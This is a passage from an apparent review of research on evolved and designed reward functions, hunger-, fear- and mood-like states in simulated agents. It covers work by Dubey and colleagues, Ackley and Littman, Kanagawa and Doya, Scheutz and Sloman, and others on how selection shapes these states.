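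### Habituation and comparison

People get used to good fortune, and they compare what they have with what they want. Both habits make them less happy. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the optimal reward framework to find out whether the habits might nevertheless help an agent learn. Their reward function has three parts:

$$f = w_1\,r + w_2\left[r - Q(s,a)\right] + w_3\left[r - \rho\right]$$

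The first part is the ordinary reward $r$ from the task. The second compares $r$ with $Q(s,a)$, the value the agent has learned to expect from that action, so a reward counts for less as it becomes familiar. The third compares $r$ with a fixed aspiration level $\rho$. Dubey and colleagues varied each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 1,330 combinations, and also searched over aspiration levels. They scored each agent only on the task reward it collected, averaged over 100 grid worlds containing food, poison and places that were hard to leave.

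In a simple world where an agent could find the food and stay there, the best agent rewarded only by comparison with an aspiration level averaged 2,097 points, while the best agent given only the task reward averaged 1,322. Dubey and colleagues explain the difference with a row of four squares. The agent starts with a value of zero for every square, and with an aspiration level of 0.95 it gets a reward of −0.95 on each empty square it visits. The squares it has visited soon have lower values than the ones it hasn't, so it moves on until it finds food. Without the comparison, empty squares all keep a value of zero, and the agent wanders.

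Expectations helped when the food moved every 1,250 steps. The agent with only the task reward collected 840 points, the comparison agent 2,669, and an agent with both comparison and expectation 2,846. An agent that earns a full point per step at the food comes to value that place at up to 100 points, because it expects the points to continue. The agent then takes a long time to unlearn that value when the food moves. With both comparison and expectation, the value levels off at about 1, so the agent gives up on the empty place much sooner.

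Comparison also had drawbacks. In a larger world with sparse food, where each meal sent the agent to a random place, the comparison agent collected 103 points, while the agent with both parts collected 130. A simplified version of this world, where each meal sent the agent back to the start, showed why. The comparison agent came to value the starting area so negatively that it partly avoided the food. In another task, the agent had to choose repeatedly between ten nearly equally good options. Comparison brought no more reward there and left the agent constantly dissatisfied. When the options kept changing, the agent that earned the most had an aspiration level that rose throughout its life, but it received less and less of its own reward.

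As with the worms, the added reward in these agents partly makes up for a weakness in the learner. The agents explore crudely, by occasionally acting at random. In a choice between ten clearly different and unchanging options, a standard algorithm that tracks its uncertainty and has no aspiration level beat all the comparison agents. Dubey and colleagues suggest that such reward functions could be useful whatever an agent's limitations, but this result counts against their suggestion.

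They assume that happiness is the reward an agent receives at each moment, and they acknowledge that this blurs the difference between liking something and wanting it. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) distinguish the two. People often enjoy what they choose less than they expected, and Robson and Samuelson argue that this gap may be useful. If satisfaction adjusts to past experience, people who foresee the adjustment may make worse choices between present and future. Separating the utility that guides their choices from the utility they experience reduces this problem.

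### Useful rewards and emotions

These studies explain why selection could favour rewards for exploring, drinking or avoiding danger as well as for reproduction. But a reward can be useful without being an emotion. The novelty bonus in the worm world is only a number calculated from a step counter and attached to one action. Although we could call it curiosity, it lacks most of the features on Anderson and Adolphs's list, such as outlasting its trigger.

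Emotions on that list are also positive or negative, but the sign of a reward is a poor guide to which. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In the boxes world, the agent learned to seek out half-open boxes although their reward was −0.01, because the alternatives had lower rewards. The best fitness-based reward functions also included a small penalty for every hungry step. There is little reason to regard this penalty as displeasure, since it probably helped only by making untried actions look attractive to an agent whose value estimates started near zero.

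A follower of Rolls could reply that emotions are the states that rewards and punishers produce, not the rewards themselves. On that view, what matters is how the reward affects the rest of the agent, and these agents are so simple that it has few effects. Rewards that depend on expectations, as in the work of Dubey and colleagues, or on features resembling psychologists' appraisals are more promising candidates. Anyone who accepts the history requirement also has reason to doubt that a reward found by exhaustive search has the right kind of history.

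### Reward as an account of agency

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue more broadly, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, that maximising a single number is too simple an account of what living things pursue. They also argue that tracing the number back to evolution does not explain why an organism has goals of its own.

A formula can combine several needs, such as hunger and thirst, into one reward. The problem is that many needs are limits to stay within, not quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal faces a 2 percent risk on each day it forages and none on days it stays in its burrow, and it can tolerate an average risk of 1 percent. It should forage on half of the days. A reward that adds points for food and subtracts points for risk cannot make this the single best policy, however the points are set. If foraging scores higher than staying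 in, the animal should always forage. If it scores lower, the animal should never forage, and if the scores are equal, every mixture of the two is equally good.

The optimal reward framework avoids part of this difficulty, since its reward function only has to steer the agent well and doesn't have to express the goal. But the framework scores agents by average fitness, which is also a single number, so it cannot express a limit on average risk either.

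Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution produces ways of life that cannot be ranked on a common scale, such as those of grass and grasshoppers. This argument is less convincing when applied to individual goals, because a grasshopper may have a complete set of preferences even if nobody can say whether it is doing better than the grass.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that when an engineer supplies an agent's reward function, the agent's standards of success are the engineer's and not its own. Some theories derive rewards from the body's need to keep conditions such as temperature within safe bounds, and attribute those bounds to evolution. But evolution requires organisms that can already maintain and copy themselves, so Hamidi and Deacon think the explanation has to start with those abilities. Their model is a hypothetical chemical system in which one process produces catalysts, another encloses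 them in a container, and each sustains the conditions for the other. Such a system can succeed or fail at keeping itself going, regardless of what anyone else wants from it. They claim that any explanation of human agency must include this, but not that it is enough.

By this standard, the agent in the boxes world has nothing at stake. It lives for a fixed number of steps whether or not it eats, and its meals only add to the experimenters' count. The simulated prey come somewhat closer, because they die if they run out of energy. But the program maintains their bodies for them, so they too would fail Hamidi and Deacon's standard.

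## Populations that inherit their reward functions

In the boxes and worm worlds, a program found the best rewards by trying many candidates and keeping the highest scorer. In other simulations, agents inherit their rewards, which evolve by selection without a program scoring them. The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman described an early and influential simulation of this kind in 1991.

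### Inherited goals and learned actions

Ackley and Littman's agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores that hunt them, walls that block them and trees that hide them. Each agent has two small neural networks, which Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. The *action network* takes in what the agent senses and picks one of four moves. The agent inherits this network's starting weights, and learning changes them. The *evaluation network* takes in the same information and returns one number for how good the situation is. The agent also inherits the evaluation network's weights, but they stay fixed for life.

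The learning signal is the change in evaluation from one step to the next:

$$r_t = E(s_t) - E(s_{t-1})$$

Here $E$ is the output of the evaluation network. Suppose an agent's network rates a square next to a plant at 0.6 and a square further away at 0.4. Stepping towards the plant gives the agent a reward of +0.2, and learning makes that move more likely in similar situations. Stepping back gives −0.2 and makes that move less likely. An agent whose network rated carnivores highly would likewise learn to approach them.

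This signal has the same form as the shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, without the discount. When the signals are summed over a whole life, the intermediate evaluations cancel, so only the final state would matter to an agent that planned to maximise the sum. Ackley and Littman's agents respond to each change as it happens, without planning, so they move step by step towards whatever their evaluation network rates highly.

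The two networks have 84 weights in total, and the genotype encodes each weight in four bits. An agent with enough energy either clones itself, with mutations, or mates with a neighbour. It dies if it starves or a carnivore kills it.

### Evolution, learning or both

Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before dying out. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest on average. Those that learned without evolving lasted almost as long, and those that evolved without learning died out much sooner.

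Learning alone did well even though evolution had not tuned the evaluation networks to favour useful things. Montana State University's *Chapter 3*, a set of lecture notes, suggests that this is because a good evaluation is easier to specify than a good rule for acting. An evaluation network only needs positive weights for plants in any direction to rate them as good, while an action network must connect each direction with the right move to approach them. A random evaluation network is therefore more likely to be useful than a random action network.

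The 1991 chapter contained no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt its simulated world and ran each type of population 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps.

| Type of population | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
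| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The three main types rank in the same order as in the original. But adding evolution to learning extended survival by only 6 percent, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. Selection can do little in 2,000 steps, and some of the effects that Ackley and Littman reported appeared only after more than three million. The new results are therefore good evidence that learning helps a population early on, but they provide little information about how inherited evaluations evolve.

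Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested agents controlled by short lists of adjustable if-then rules. Populations of these agents that learned but did not evolve survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than the neural-network populations that did both. So over short runs, the design of the controller mattered more than whether it evolved.

### How learned behaviour can become inborn

Children do not inherit what their parents learned, but learning can still affect what evolves. In 1896, James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan both proposed a way for this to happen, now usually called the *Baldwin effect*. Suppose a useful behaviour depends on several traits, and an animal that inherits only some of them can learn the rest. Learning keeps such animals alive, which gives their descendants time to acquire the missing traits by mutation. Because learning takes time and involves mistakes, selection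 then favours descendants that have less to learn. After many generations, the behaviour may be inborn.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan modelled this process in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each individual in their model has 20 connections, and only one combination of settings brings any benefit. A gene can fix a connection correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it open. An individual has 1,000 attempts to guess the settings of its open connections, and the sooner it succeeds, the more likely it is to reproduce.

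A random set of 20 fixed connections has about one chance in a million of being right, and being nearly right brings no benefit, so selection cannot favour partial solutions. Hinton and Nowlan left half of the genes open at the start. About one founder in 300 then has no wrong connections and may guess the open ones correctly. Of these founders, those with more correct connections have fewer to guess and usually succeed sooner, so selection can build up the solution gradually.

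Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that this experiment showed only that selection readily favours an ability to learn, whereas the Baldwin effect also requires the learned behaviour to become innate. They estimated how likely the behaviour was to become innate and how long this took, and found that learning could raise the chance by several orders of magnitude. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* criticises researchers for studying the benefits of learning and neglecting its costs. Without those costs, an animal born with a behaviour has no advantage over one that learns it. Mitchell and Forrest add that if learning is too easy, there is little pressure for the behaviour to become innate.

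Ackley and Littman found signs of the effect in their agents' genes. Genes that matter tend to stay the same across a population because agents with harmful mutations in them leave fewer offspring, while genes that make no difference vary freely. Early in a run, the genes for evaluating nearby food stayed fairly constant and those for the initial response to food varied. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman thought that agents at first had to learn to approach food, so they needed an evaluation network that rated food as good, but that this evaluation no longer mattered much once their descendants approached food from birth. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength.

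Ackley and Littman also reported *shielding*, in which well-adapted inborn behaviour protects a badly adapted evaluation from selection. For example, an agent might flee carnivores from birth but inherit an evaluation network that rates them as good. As long as the inborn behaviour keeps the agent safe, the bad evaluation does little harm and can pass to its offspring. An observer who looked only at the evaluation network could easily misjudge what had helped the agent's ancestors survive.

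Neither effect can occur in this form in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations. Every newborn starts with a random network and must learn all its behaviour, so no inborn response to food or predators can replace a reward or protect a bad one. Their agents combine inherited rewards with learned behaviour, but *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) points out that a division between evolved and learned parts does not alone demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

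### Evolved rewards for food and movement

Before introducing predators, Kanagawa and Doya studied a world with only food and one species in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024). The reward formula had two inherited weights, one for eating and one for the strength of the agent's movement. They expected a positive weight for food, because eating provides energy, and a negative weight for movement, because moving uses energy.

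Each run began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero. Birth and death depended on energy and age, as in the predator study, and a parent gave 40 percent of its energy to its child. The population's survival was sensitive to the settings, and doubling the energy used for movement wiped it out in all ten test runs. With the chosen settings, runs of about ten million steps produced 300 to 400 generations. Kanagawa and Doya did five such runs, each with a different *seed*, the number that determines the random events in a simulation.

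The food weight became positive in all five runs and ended above 4 in most agents, on a scale from −10 to 10. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, which otherwise receive no useful signal until they happen to find food. Once an agent has learned to forage, the same reward may lead it to waste energy.

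Chance may also have contributed. Very large mutations were possible here too, and without the limits, a weight that selection did not affect would have had a 50% chance of ending more than 7 points from zero after 350 generations. A large weight is therefore weak evidence of selection. The food weight had the same sign in every run, which is stronger evidence.

Kanagawa and Doya then packed the same amount of food into a smaller square, where the average agent lived for 120,668 steps instead of 6,310. The food weight rose only slightly above zero, and the movement weight showed no clear tendency. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that plentiful food weakens selection and can stop evolution. But because the agents lived nineteen times as long, there were also far fewer births, and so fewer mutations for selection to act on.

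In another version, most of the food appeared in one area, which moved to the next corner every 1,000 meals. Agents lived about as long as in the original world, but the movement weight was now mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya think that learning matters more when food is unevenly spread, and that this favours rewards that save energy.

Adding worse kinds of food produced the least expected results. One kind provided a fifth of the normal energy, and the weight for eating it ranged from clearly negative to positive, even though eating it always helped a little. A negative weight might have kept agents free to look for better food. Another kind was poison, which reduced an agent's energy by about half a unit. The weight for eating it became positive in most runs, although it stayed below the weight for normal food.

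According to Kanagawa and Doya, selection reliably shapes the most important reward and lets the less important ones vary, much as tastes vary among people. The liking for poison could have spread along with a strong liking for normal food, without itself being selected for.

### Adding predators

Darwin noticed that finches in the Galápagos, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of people. Nobody can rerun the finches' evolution with predators, but a simulation can run with or without them. Kanagawa and Doya therefore added predators as a second species, along with two more inherited weights, one for seeing prey and one for seeing predators. Predators have the same four-weight reward formula as prey, except that their weight for eating applies to the prey they catch.

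Prey gain energy from food that regrows at random places, one item every two steps in the default setting. A predator gains 60 percent of the energy of each prey it eats, roughly 6 to 10 units. It needs about 250 units before it is likely to reproduce, so it must first eat at least two dozen prey. Predators also use energy about ten times as fast as prey do, but otherwise the same kinds of rules govern life and death in both species.

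In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, an animal with enough energy reproduces automatically, so there is no mating decision for a reward to influence. In some other simulations, agents must decide when to mate, and Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) note that learning can then make them reproduce intensively or hardly at all.

The sensors also simplify the problem by reporting predators and prey separately. A real animal has to recognise a predator by its shape, movement or smell, and a new predator may not resemble the old ones. The simulated prey can tell predators from everything else at birth, so the experiment can show when a dislike of predators spreads, but not how animals come to recognise danger.

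Each default run started with 150 prey and 10 predators and lasted ten million steps. In that time, the predators went through 47 to 59 generations, about a tenth as many as the prey. The two populations rose and fell in cycles of roughly a million steps, as in standard mathematical models of predation. Prey multiplied when predators were scarce and declined as predators became common. One cycle lasted about 50 generations of prey, so a lineage of prey experienced both safe and dangerous periods.

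### Dislike of predators in some runs and attraction in others

In three of the five default runs, most prey had negative weights for seeing predators. In the other two, most had positive weights for seeing predators, along with strongly positive weights for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups protected these prey well enough that they no longer needed to avoid predators individually.

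That could explain why the weight did not become negative, but not why it became positive. Drift is one possible reason. With the mutations used here, a weight under no selection would typically end up ten or twenty points from zero after 480 generations. Most prey in one of the runs had predator weights between −40 and 0, so the size of these weights is weak evidence of selection. Each run contains thousands of prey, but they reproduce without mating, so those alive at the end descend from a few lines, and a run amounts to only a few independent results. Three negative outcomes out of five is about what we would expect if positive and negative weights were equally likely.

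One run with more dangerous predators gives further evidence that selection acted on the predator weight. The number of prey collapsed, and their average predator weight fell sharply at the same time. Kanagawa and Doya infer that predators had eaten many of the prey with higher weights. A more direct test would be to change only this weight in some newborn prey and count their descendants, but Kanagawa and Doya do not report one.

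The predators evolved too. In the two runs where prey were attracted to predators, the predators' weight for seeing prey stayed near zero, but in most other runs it became positive. Predators have less need to search for prey that approach them. Predators also tended to evolve a positive weight for seeing each other, perhaps because following another predator leads to places with more prey.

### Two ways of surviving in one population

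Prey with opposite responses to predators could live side by side. In one of the runs where negative weights eventually dominated, the family tree of the prey split into two main branches after about five million steps. Most prey in the first branch had positive weights for predators and were attracted to each other. Prey in the second branch mostly disliked both predators and other prey.

Kanagawa and Doya compared how the two branches behaved from six million steps onwards. Prey in the first branch formed larger groups, while more prey in the second lived alone. Prey in the second also reacted more strongly to a predator at close range. Kanagawa and Doya measured this reaction as the difference between the forces on an animal's left and right sides, which shows how hard it turned but not in which direction. Since these prey lost points for having a predator in view, they were probably turning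 away. The distance sensors face forwards, so an animal that turns its back on a predator ends the penalty at once and can then escape by moving forward.

The solitary branch was smaller at first but overtook the social one between eight and nine million steps. It therefore had an advantage at that time, though not necessarily because of its predator weight, since the branches also differed in their attraction to other prey. All the other runs also contained prey with both kinds of predator weight. Kanagawa and Doya think a strategy may sometimes do well because most of the population is doing the opposite. If so, no single reward function is best in this world, because the value of each depends on how common it is. The optimal reward problem assumes a fixed set of worlds and does not account for this dependence.

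### More dangerous predators and different food supplies

Kanagawa and Doya varied the width of the predators' mouths to change how easily they could catch prey. They also varied how fast food regrew, and in a final experiment they replaced the predators with pitfalls. They aimed for five usable runs in each setting and excluded runs in which a species died out.

| Setting | Runs kept | Mean number of prey | Mean number of predators | Prey's weight for predators or pitfalls |
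|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 of 5 | 349 | 23 | Negative in three runs, positive in two |
| Small mouths | 5 of 5 | 398 | 23 | Less negative than default |
| Large mouths | 5 of 6 | 331 | 22 | More negative than default |
| Less food | 5 of 6 | 375 | 19 | Similar to default |
| More food | 5 of 13 | 342 | 25 | Mostly positive |
| Pitfalls | 5 of 7 | 424 | none | Positive in all five runs |

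When predators had larger mouths, prey evolved a stronger dislike of predators and a stronger attraction to other prey. This is the study's clearest evidence that predation favours both. The prey's reward weight for food also fell, which suggests that food mattered less to them than safety did.

In most of the runs, the predators with large mouths evolved a negative weight for eating, so catching prey lowered their reward. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint kept them from wiping out their food supply. In the run the researchers left out, predators that were strongly rewarded for eating went extinct after two million steps, following the collapse of the prey population.

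Ackley found a similar conflict between individual and population. According to "Artificial Evolution", a chapter of the journalist Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, Ackley edited the genes of his evolved agents by hand so that they could use resources they had been missing. The edited agents did better as individuals, but their populations were always smaller, and he doubted that they would last.

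However, a benefit to the whole population does not explain how restraint spreads. A greedy predator among restrained ones would eat more and leave more offspring, at least until the prey ran out. Predators with large mouths may also have caught enough prey by bumping into them that they had little need for a reward for eating, and its weight could have drifted below zero.

Changing the food supply had less predictable effects. Extra food supported more predators, which ate the prey, so the number of prey did not increase. When food was scarce, more prey evolved a dislike of other prey. Kanagawa and Doya think finding food away from others became more important than the protection of a group.

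Scarce food had little effect on the prey's dislike of predators. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to the fall in the number of predators, which reduced the danger. That cannot be the whole explanation, because extra food raised the number of predators and so should have strengthened the dislike, yet most prey in those runs were attracted to predators.

This comparison is harder to interpret because it excludes runs in which a species died out. With extra food, Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation 13 times to obtain five runs in which both species survived. A population's survival depends partly on its rewards, as the extinction of the greedy predators shows, so the eight excluded runs may have differed from the other five in the weights that the study compares. The five runs show what rewards animals have when both species survive, but not necessarily how extra food usually affects the evolution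 of those rewards.

### Attraction to pitfalls

The final experiment tested whether any source of harm would produce a fear-like reward. Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls, each of which took 10 units of energy from an agent that ran into it. This loss could kill a hungry agent, and many agents died near the pitfalls, but the reward weight for seeing pitfalls became positive in all five reported runs.

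Food seems to be the reason. It regrew at random places, but much of it collected around the pitfalls, presumably because agents ate the food in safer places first. An agent that liked being near pitfalls would find this food, and one with plenty of energy could survive a fall. Some survived three or four. The inherited weight reflected the balance between the danger of a pitfall and the food around it. The agents could not easily learn to avoid the damage for themselves, because their reward formula had no term for losing energy.

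The weight for seeing other agents was negative in all five runs, whereas prey living with predators usually evolved a positive one. This supports the idea that predators make living in groups worthwhile.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting was important in the evolution of a fear-like reward. Replacing predators with pitfalls removed the chasing, but it also made the danger less deadly, stopped it from multiplying when victims were plentiful, and changed where the food was, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. The pitfalls were also in the same places in every run, so all five results could depend on one layout. Removing the food around the pitfalls, or making every fall fatal, would show whether a stationary danger can produce the same dislike as a predator.

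## When hunger-like and mood-like states pay off under selection

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, an inherited reward affects an animal's behaviour only by changing what it learns. Hunger acts more directly, since a hungry animal seeks food more eagerly than a full one even if neither has learned anything since its last meal. Other experimenters have given agents hunger-like or mood-like states to find out when selection favours such states.

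An affective control state lasts for a while, sums up an agent's past or the condition of its body, and in the clearest cases changes many responses at once. A reward signal need not do any of these things. For example, the penalty a prey animal receives for seeing a predator applies to a single step.

Scheutz and Sloman (2001), in *Affect and Agent Control*, distinguish affective states from information. They count only desire-like states as affective. An agent tries to change the world to fit its desire-like states, whereas it adjusts its belief-like states to fit the world. A reading of the agent's energy level is therefore just information, but the gap between that reading and a target level becomes hunger once the agent uses it to decide how strongly to pursue food.

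### Agents with and without hunger

Scheutz and Sloman's agents move around a square area where food appears at random places and vanishes if no agent eats it in time. They die if they run out of energy, or if they touch another agent or one of the lethal objects, half of which move. At each step, an agent adds up the directions to the food it can smell and the lethal objects it can detect, and moves in the direction

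$$d = g_{\text{food}}\,F + g_{\text{lethal}}\,L$$

Here $F$ and $L$ are the summed directions, and each $g$ is a *gain*, which sets how strongly that kind of object attracts or repels the agent. In reactive agents both gains are constant. Hunger agents have one extra component, which raises the food gain when energy is low and lowers it when energy is high. A hunger agent with high energy tends to avoid food, and so avoids the other agents that gather around the food.

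This hunger is a minimal affective control state. It lasts only because energy levels change slowly, and it alters only one response.

Once agents are old enough to reproduce, they use energy to make copies of themselves. Scheutz and Sloman started some runs with five agents of one kind and others with five of each kind, then counted the survivors after 10,000 steps. Each figure in the table is an average over ten runs.

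| Static and moving lethal objects | Reactive agents alone | Hunger agents alone | Reactive agents in mixed group | Hunger agents in mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of each | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| 10 of each | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 30 of each | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| 50 of each | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Hunger agents did better than reactive agents when alone and almost completely replaced them in mixed groups. Their advantage shrank when food was scarcer, because an agent that waits until it is hungry may then find no food.

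In Scheutz and Sloman's simulations, hunger gave agents an advantage only when they had offspring. Hunger agents spend less time crowding around food, so their young start life with fewer competitors nearby. When Scheutz and Sloman switched off reproduction and compared lifespans or numbers of survivors, the reactive agents almost always did slightly better. This counts against the obvious explanation that hunger helps an agent feed itself at the right times.

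If hunger spread in this world because it kept families from crowding together, then that is its etiological function, and keeping the agent fed may not be. Hunger was closer to the familiar kind in a version where agents needed both food and water. Agents with hunger and thirst then did better even without reproduction, because an agent that always goes to the nearest resource can die of thirst surrounded by food.

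### Evolving hunger from agents without it

These comparisons show that agents designed with hunger do better than agents without it. They don't show whether hunger would evolve, since a useful state may be hard to reach by small mutations. Scheutz and Sloman tested in two ways whether it would.

In one experiment, every agent had an energy sensor connected to its food gain by a weight that started at a small random value, positive or negative. A positive weight makes food more attractive to a hungry agent, and a negative one makes it less so. Each offspring had a one in three chance of a mutation that raised or lowered the weight by 0.05. After about 40 generations, the average weight was positive in every run that left survivors, ranging from 0.07 to 0.33. The consistent sign is good evidence of selection, but the size of the weights is weak evidence, because random mutation alone would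 typically move a weight by almost 0.2 in that time.

However, many populations died out before hunger evolved. Hunger evolved in five of ten runs with no lethal objects, in two of ten with 30 of each kind, and in none with 40 or 50. Agents designed to have hunger had survived in all of these worlds. Agents whose weights are still random often make fatal mistakes, and in the most dangerous worlds their populations died out before they could improve enough to survive.

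The other experiment started with only reactive agents. Each of their offspring had a 25 percent chance of being born with the extra component, again with a random weight. By the end, no reactive agents were left, but mutation alone could have produced this result. If the component was never lost again, only about one line of descent in 100,000 would still lack it after 40 generations. Scheutz and Sloman report that the result also held when the chance was 5 percent, which is more informative because mutation alone would then have left about 13 percent of lines reactive. The weights are even better evidence of selection, because they started out random and ended up positive, averaging around 0.2.

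In both experiments, the designers supplied the energy sensor and a place to connect it. Selection determined only whether agents used the connection and in which direction, much as it determined the sign of the prey's reward weights.

### Fear-like and anger-like states

Scheutz extended the approach to fear and anger in another study from 2001 and in *The Evolution of Affective States and Social Control*. The agents in the later paper respond to food, water, obstacles and other agents, and a small neural network can adjust the gain for each. When an agent is about to collide with something, an alarm activates a unit in this network. The unit's activity fades gradually, so the state outlasts its trigger, which is one of the features of emotion that Anderson and Adolphs list.

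Scheutz calls the state "fear-like" if it makes the agent keep further away from obstacles or other agents, and "anger-like" if it draws the agent towards them. The founding agents had none of these adjustments, but mutation could introduce them. With 40 obstacles and small mutations, agents were still alive after 100,000 steps in 13 of 20 runs.

Hunger evolved most often. Thirst was less common, probably because water was plentiful. Fear of both obstacles and other agents evolved in about a third of cases, and the rest had various combinations of fear and anger. If each of the two weights were equally likely to end up positive or negative, a quarter of cases would show both fears by chance, so a third is only weak evidence that selection favoured fear. But populations with both fears tended to be large, which Scheutz again attributes to agents spreading out.

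Scheutz's accounts of anger in the 2001 study are inconsistent. The later paper says the study produced agents with various combinations of fear and anger, but his review, *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, reports that fear-like states were likely to evolve and anger-like ones were not.

Scheutz also tested whether it helps to perceive another agent's fear. Normally, two agents about to collide both back away. An added rule made some agents stay put unless their own fear exceeded the other's by a set margin. In mixed groups, agents with a margin of up to 0.2 clearly outperformed those without the rule, because they could stay near food while their rivals retreated. With a margin of 0.5 or more the advantage disappeared, because pairs of agents with the rule stood facing each other and used up their energy. Scheutz wrote this rule by hand, so the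 test shows that perceiving fear can be useful but not that the ability would evolve.

### When mood is worth having

Hunger depends on the present state of the body, while mood depends more on recent events, including ones unrelated to the decision at hand. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood*, define moods as relatively lasting states that arise when good or bad experiences change an individual's threshold for responding to later events. An anxious animal needs less evidence of danger before it reacts, and a depressed one needs more evidence of a reward before it makes an effort.

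The best threshold for reacting to an event depends on how likely the event is and how bad each kind of mistake is. Running from a harmless rustle wastes a little energy, while ignoring a predator can be fatal, so an animal should put up with many false alarms. This explains why fear is easily triggered, but not why a recent fright should change the threshold. Nettle and Bateson therefore compare animals that have moods with imaginary animals that react emotionally to events but always return to the same thresholds.

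Moods are more useful when the past predicts the future. Suppose predators are around on half of all days. An animal gains 4 units by going out on a safe day, loses 6 by going out on a dangerous one, and gains nothing by staying in. An animal that ignores its experience should always stay in, because going out would lose it an average of 1 unit a day.

Now suppose a second animal goes out only when the previous day was safe, which it can tell even from its burrow. Let $q$ be the probability that a day is like the one before. The animal goes out on half of all days, so its average gain per day is

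$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[4q - 6(1-q)\right] = 5q - 3$$

If each day is independent of the last, $q$ is 0.5 and the animal loses half a unit a day, so it would do better without moods. It breaks even at $q = 0.6$ and gains 1.5 units a day at $q = 0.9$. At $q = 1$ it gains 2 units a day, but so would an animal that chose its behaviour on the first day and never changed it. Nettle and Bateson conclude that changeable moods are most useful between these extremes, when conditions last for a while but eventually change.

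The animal's physical condition also persists from day to day. A lame animal will probably still be lame tomorrow, and it is in more danger if caught off guard. An animal that finds no food both learns that food is scarce and becomes less able to cope with scarcity.

A general mood can serve an animal in place of separate memories of each danger and reward, because a very brief summary can be enough. Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013) show this in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*. In their model, an animal meets another that may be predator or prey, and collects noisy evidence until it reaches one threshold for approaching or another for avoiding. The best thresholds depend on five things: the risk of meeting a predator, the speed of predators, the speed and size of prey, and the animal's own condition. But the animal decides using only the two thresholds, so it can store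 all it needs in two lasting numbers. Trimmer and colleagues relate these numbers to how positive and how aroused a mood is.

The role of the animal's condition is easiest to see if we ignore the time it takes to decide. Let $p$ be the probability that the other animal is a predator, $V$ the value of the animal's remaining life, $C$ the value of a meal, and $S$ the chance of surviving if it avoids a predator. Approaching a predator is always fatal in the model. Approaching is then worth $(1-p)(V + C)$, and avoiding is worth $(1-p)V + pSV$, so the animal should approach when

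$$(1-p)\,C > p\,S\,V$$

A starving animal has a low $V$, so it should take greater risks. In the model this puts it in a *more* positive mood than a well-fed one, which Trimmer and colleagues admit is counterintuitive. This result also conflicts with the account in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar and colleagues, 2016), which treats mood as a running average of how far recent outcomes have exceeded or fallen short of expectations, and argues that moods make learning about natural environments more efficient. On this account, a starving animal would usually be in a bad mood, even if it were ready to take risks.

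A general mood also has the drawback of mixing up events with different causes. Scheutz's review describes a robot that asks people for directions in a noisy place, where its speech recognition often fails. Each failure raises a variable for negative mood, which lowers the robot's estimate of how useful asking is, so it gives up before wasting too much effort. But failures at unrelated tasks raise the same variable and lower that estimate just as much. Scheutz regards mood as a substitute for better records when an agent doesn't have them.

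### Punishment and the evolution of mood

Nettle and Bateson's theory predicts when mood should be useful but leaves open what it should make an agent do. Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025), in *Normative Feeling*, let selection settle this in a population that shares one supply of food. Mood is a single number $M$ that changes at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = \beta\left(M_t + \alpha \sum_i W_i S_i\right)$$

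The $S_i$ are eight signals, including unsatisfied appetite, recent gain or loss of energy, injury from punishment and the sight of others being punished. One is a dummy signal, unconnected to anything, which serves as a baseline. The weights $W_i$ determine which way each signal pushes mood, $\alpha$ sets how strongly mood reacts, and $\beta$ how much of it remains at the next step. Mood then changes how much the agent tries to eat:

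$$\text{bite} = B + w_B M$$

Here $B$ is the agent's normal bite size. Mood also shifts how large a bite the agent will tolerate from others, so one lasting state affects two kinds of behaviour. Agents inherit all of these parameters except the signals and the current mood, and they start with random values.

Each run begins with 100 agents, and the food supply rises and falls between 0 and 20 new units per step. Agents reproduce when their energy exceeds 10, without a separate fitness score, and die when it drops below zero. They also have a 1 percent chance of dying at each step, so a run of 2,000 steps lasts at least 20 average lifetimes.

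Anagnou and colleagues ran two versions of their simulation 1,000 times each. In the competition version, agents affect one another only by eating the shared food. In the punishment version, each agent also checks how much the previous ten agents ate and deducts 0.6 units of energy from any that ate more than it tolerates, which uses 0.06 units of its own energy.

Under competition, nearly all populations evolved to eat as much as possible, and the variance in average bite size between populations was only 0.002. Under punishment, the variance was 0.038, as some populations settled on large bites and others on small ones. An agent can eat little and avoid punishment, or eat a lot and accept the losses from being punished. Either strategy can work if enough other agents behave compatibly.

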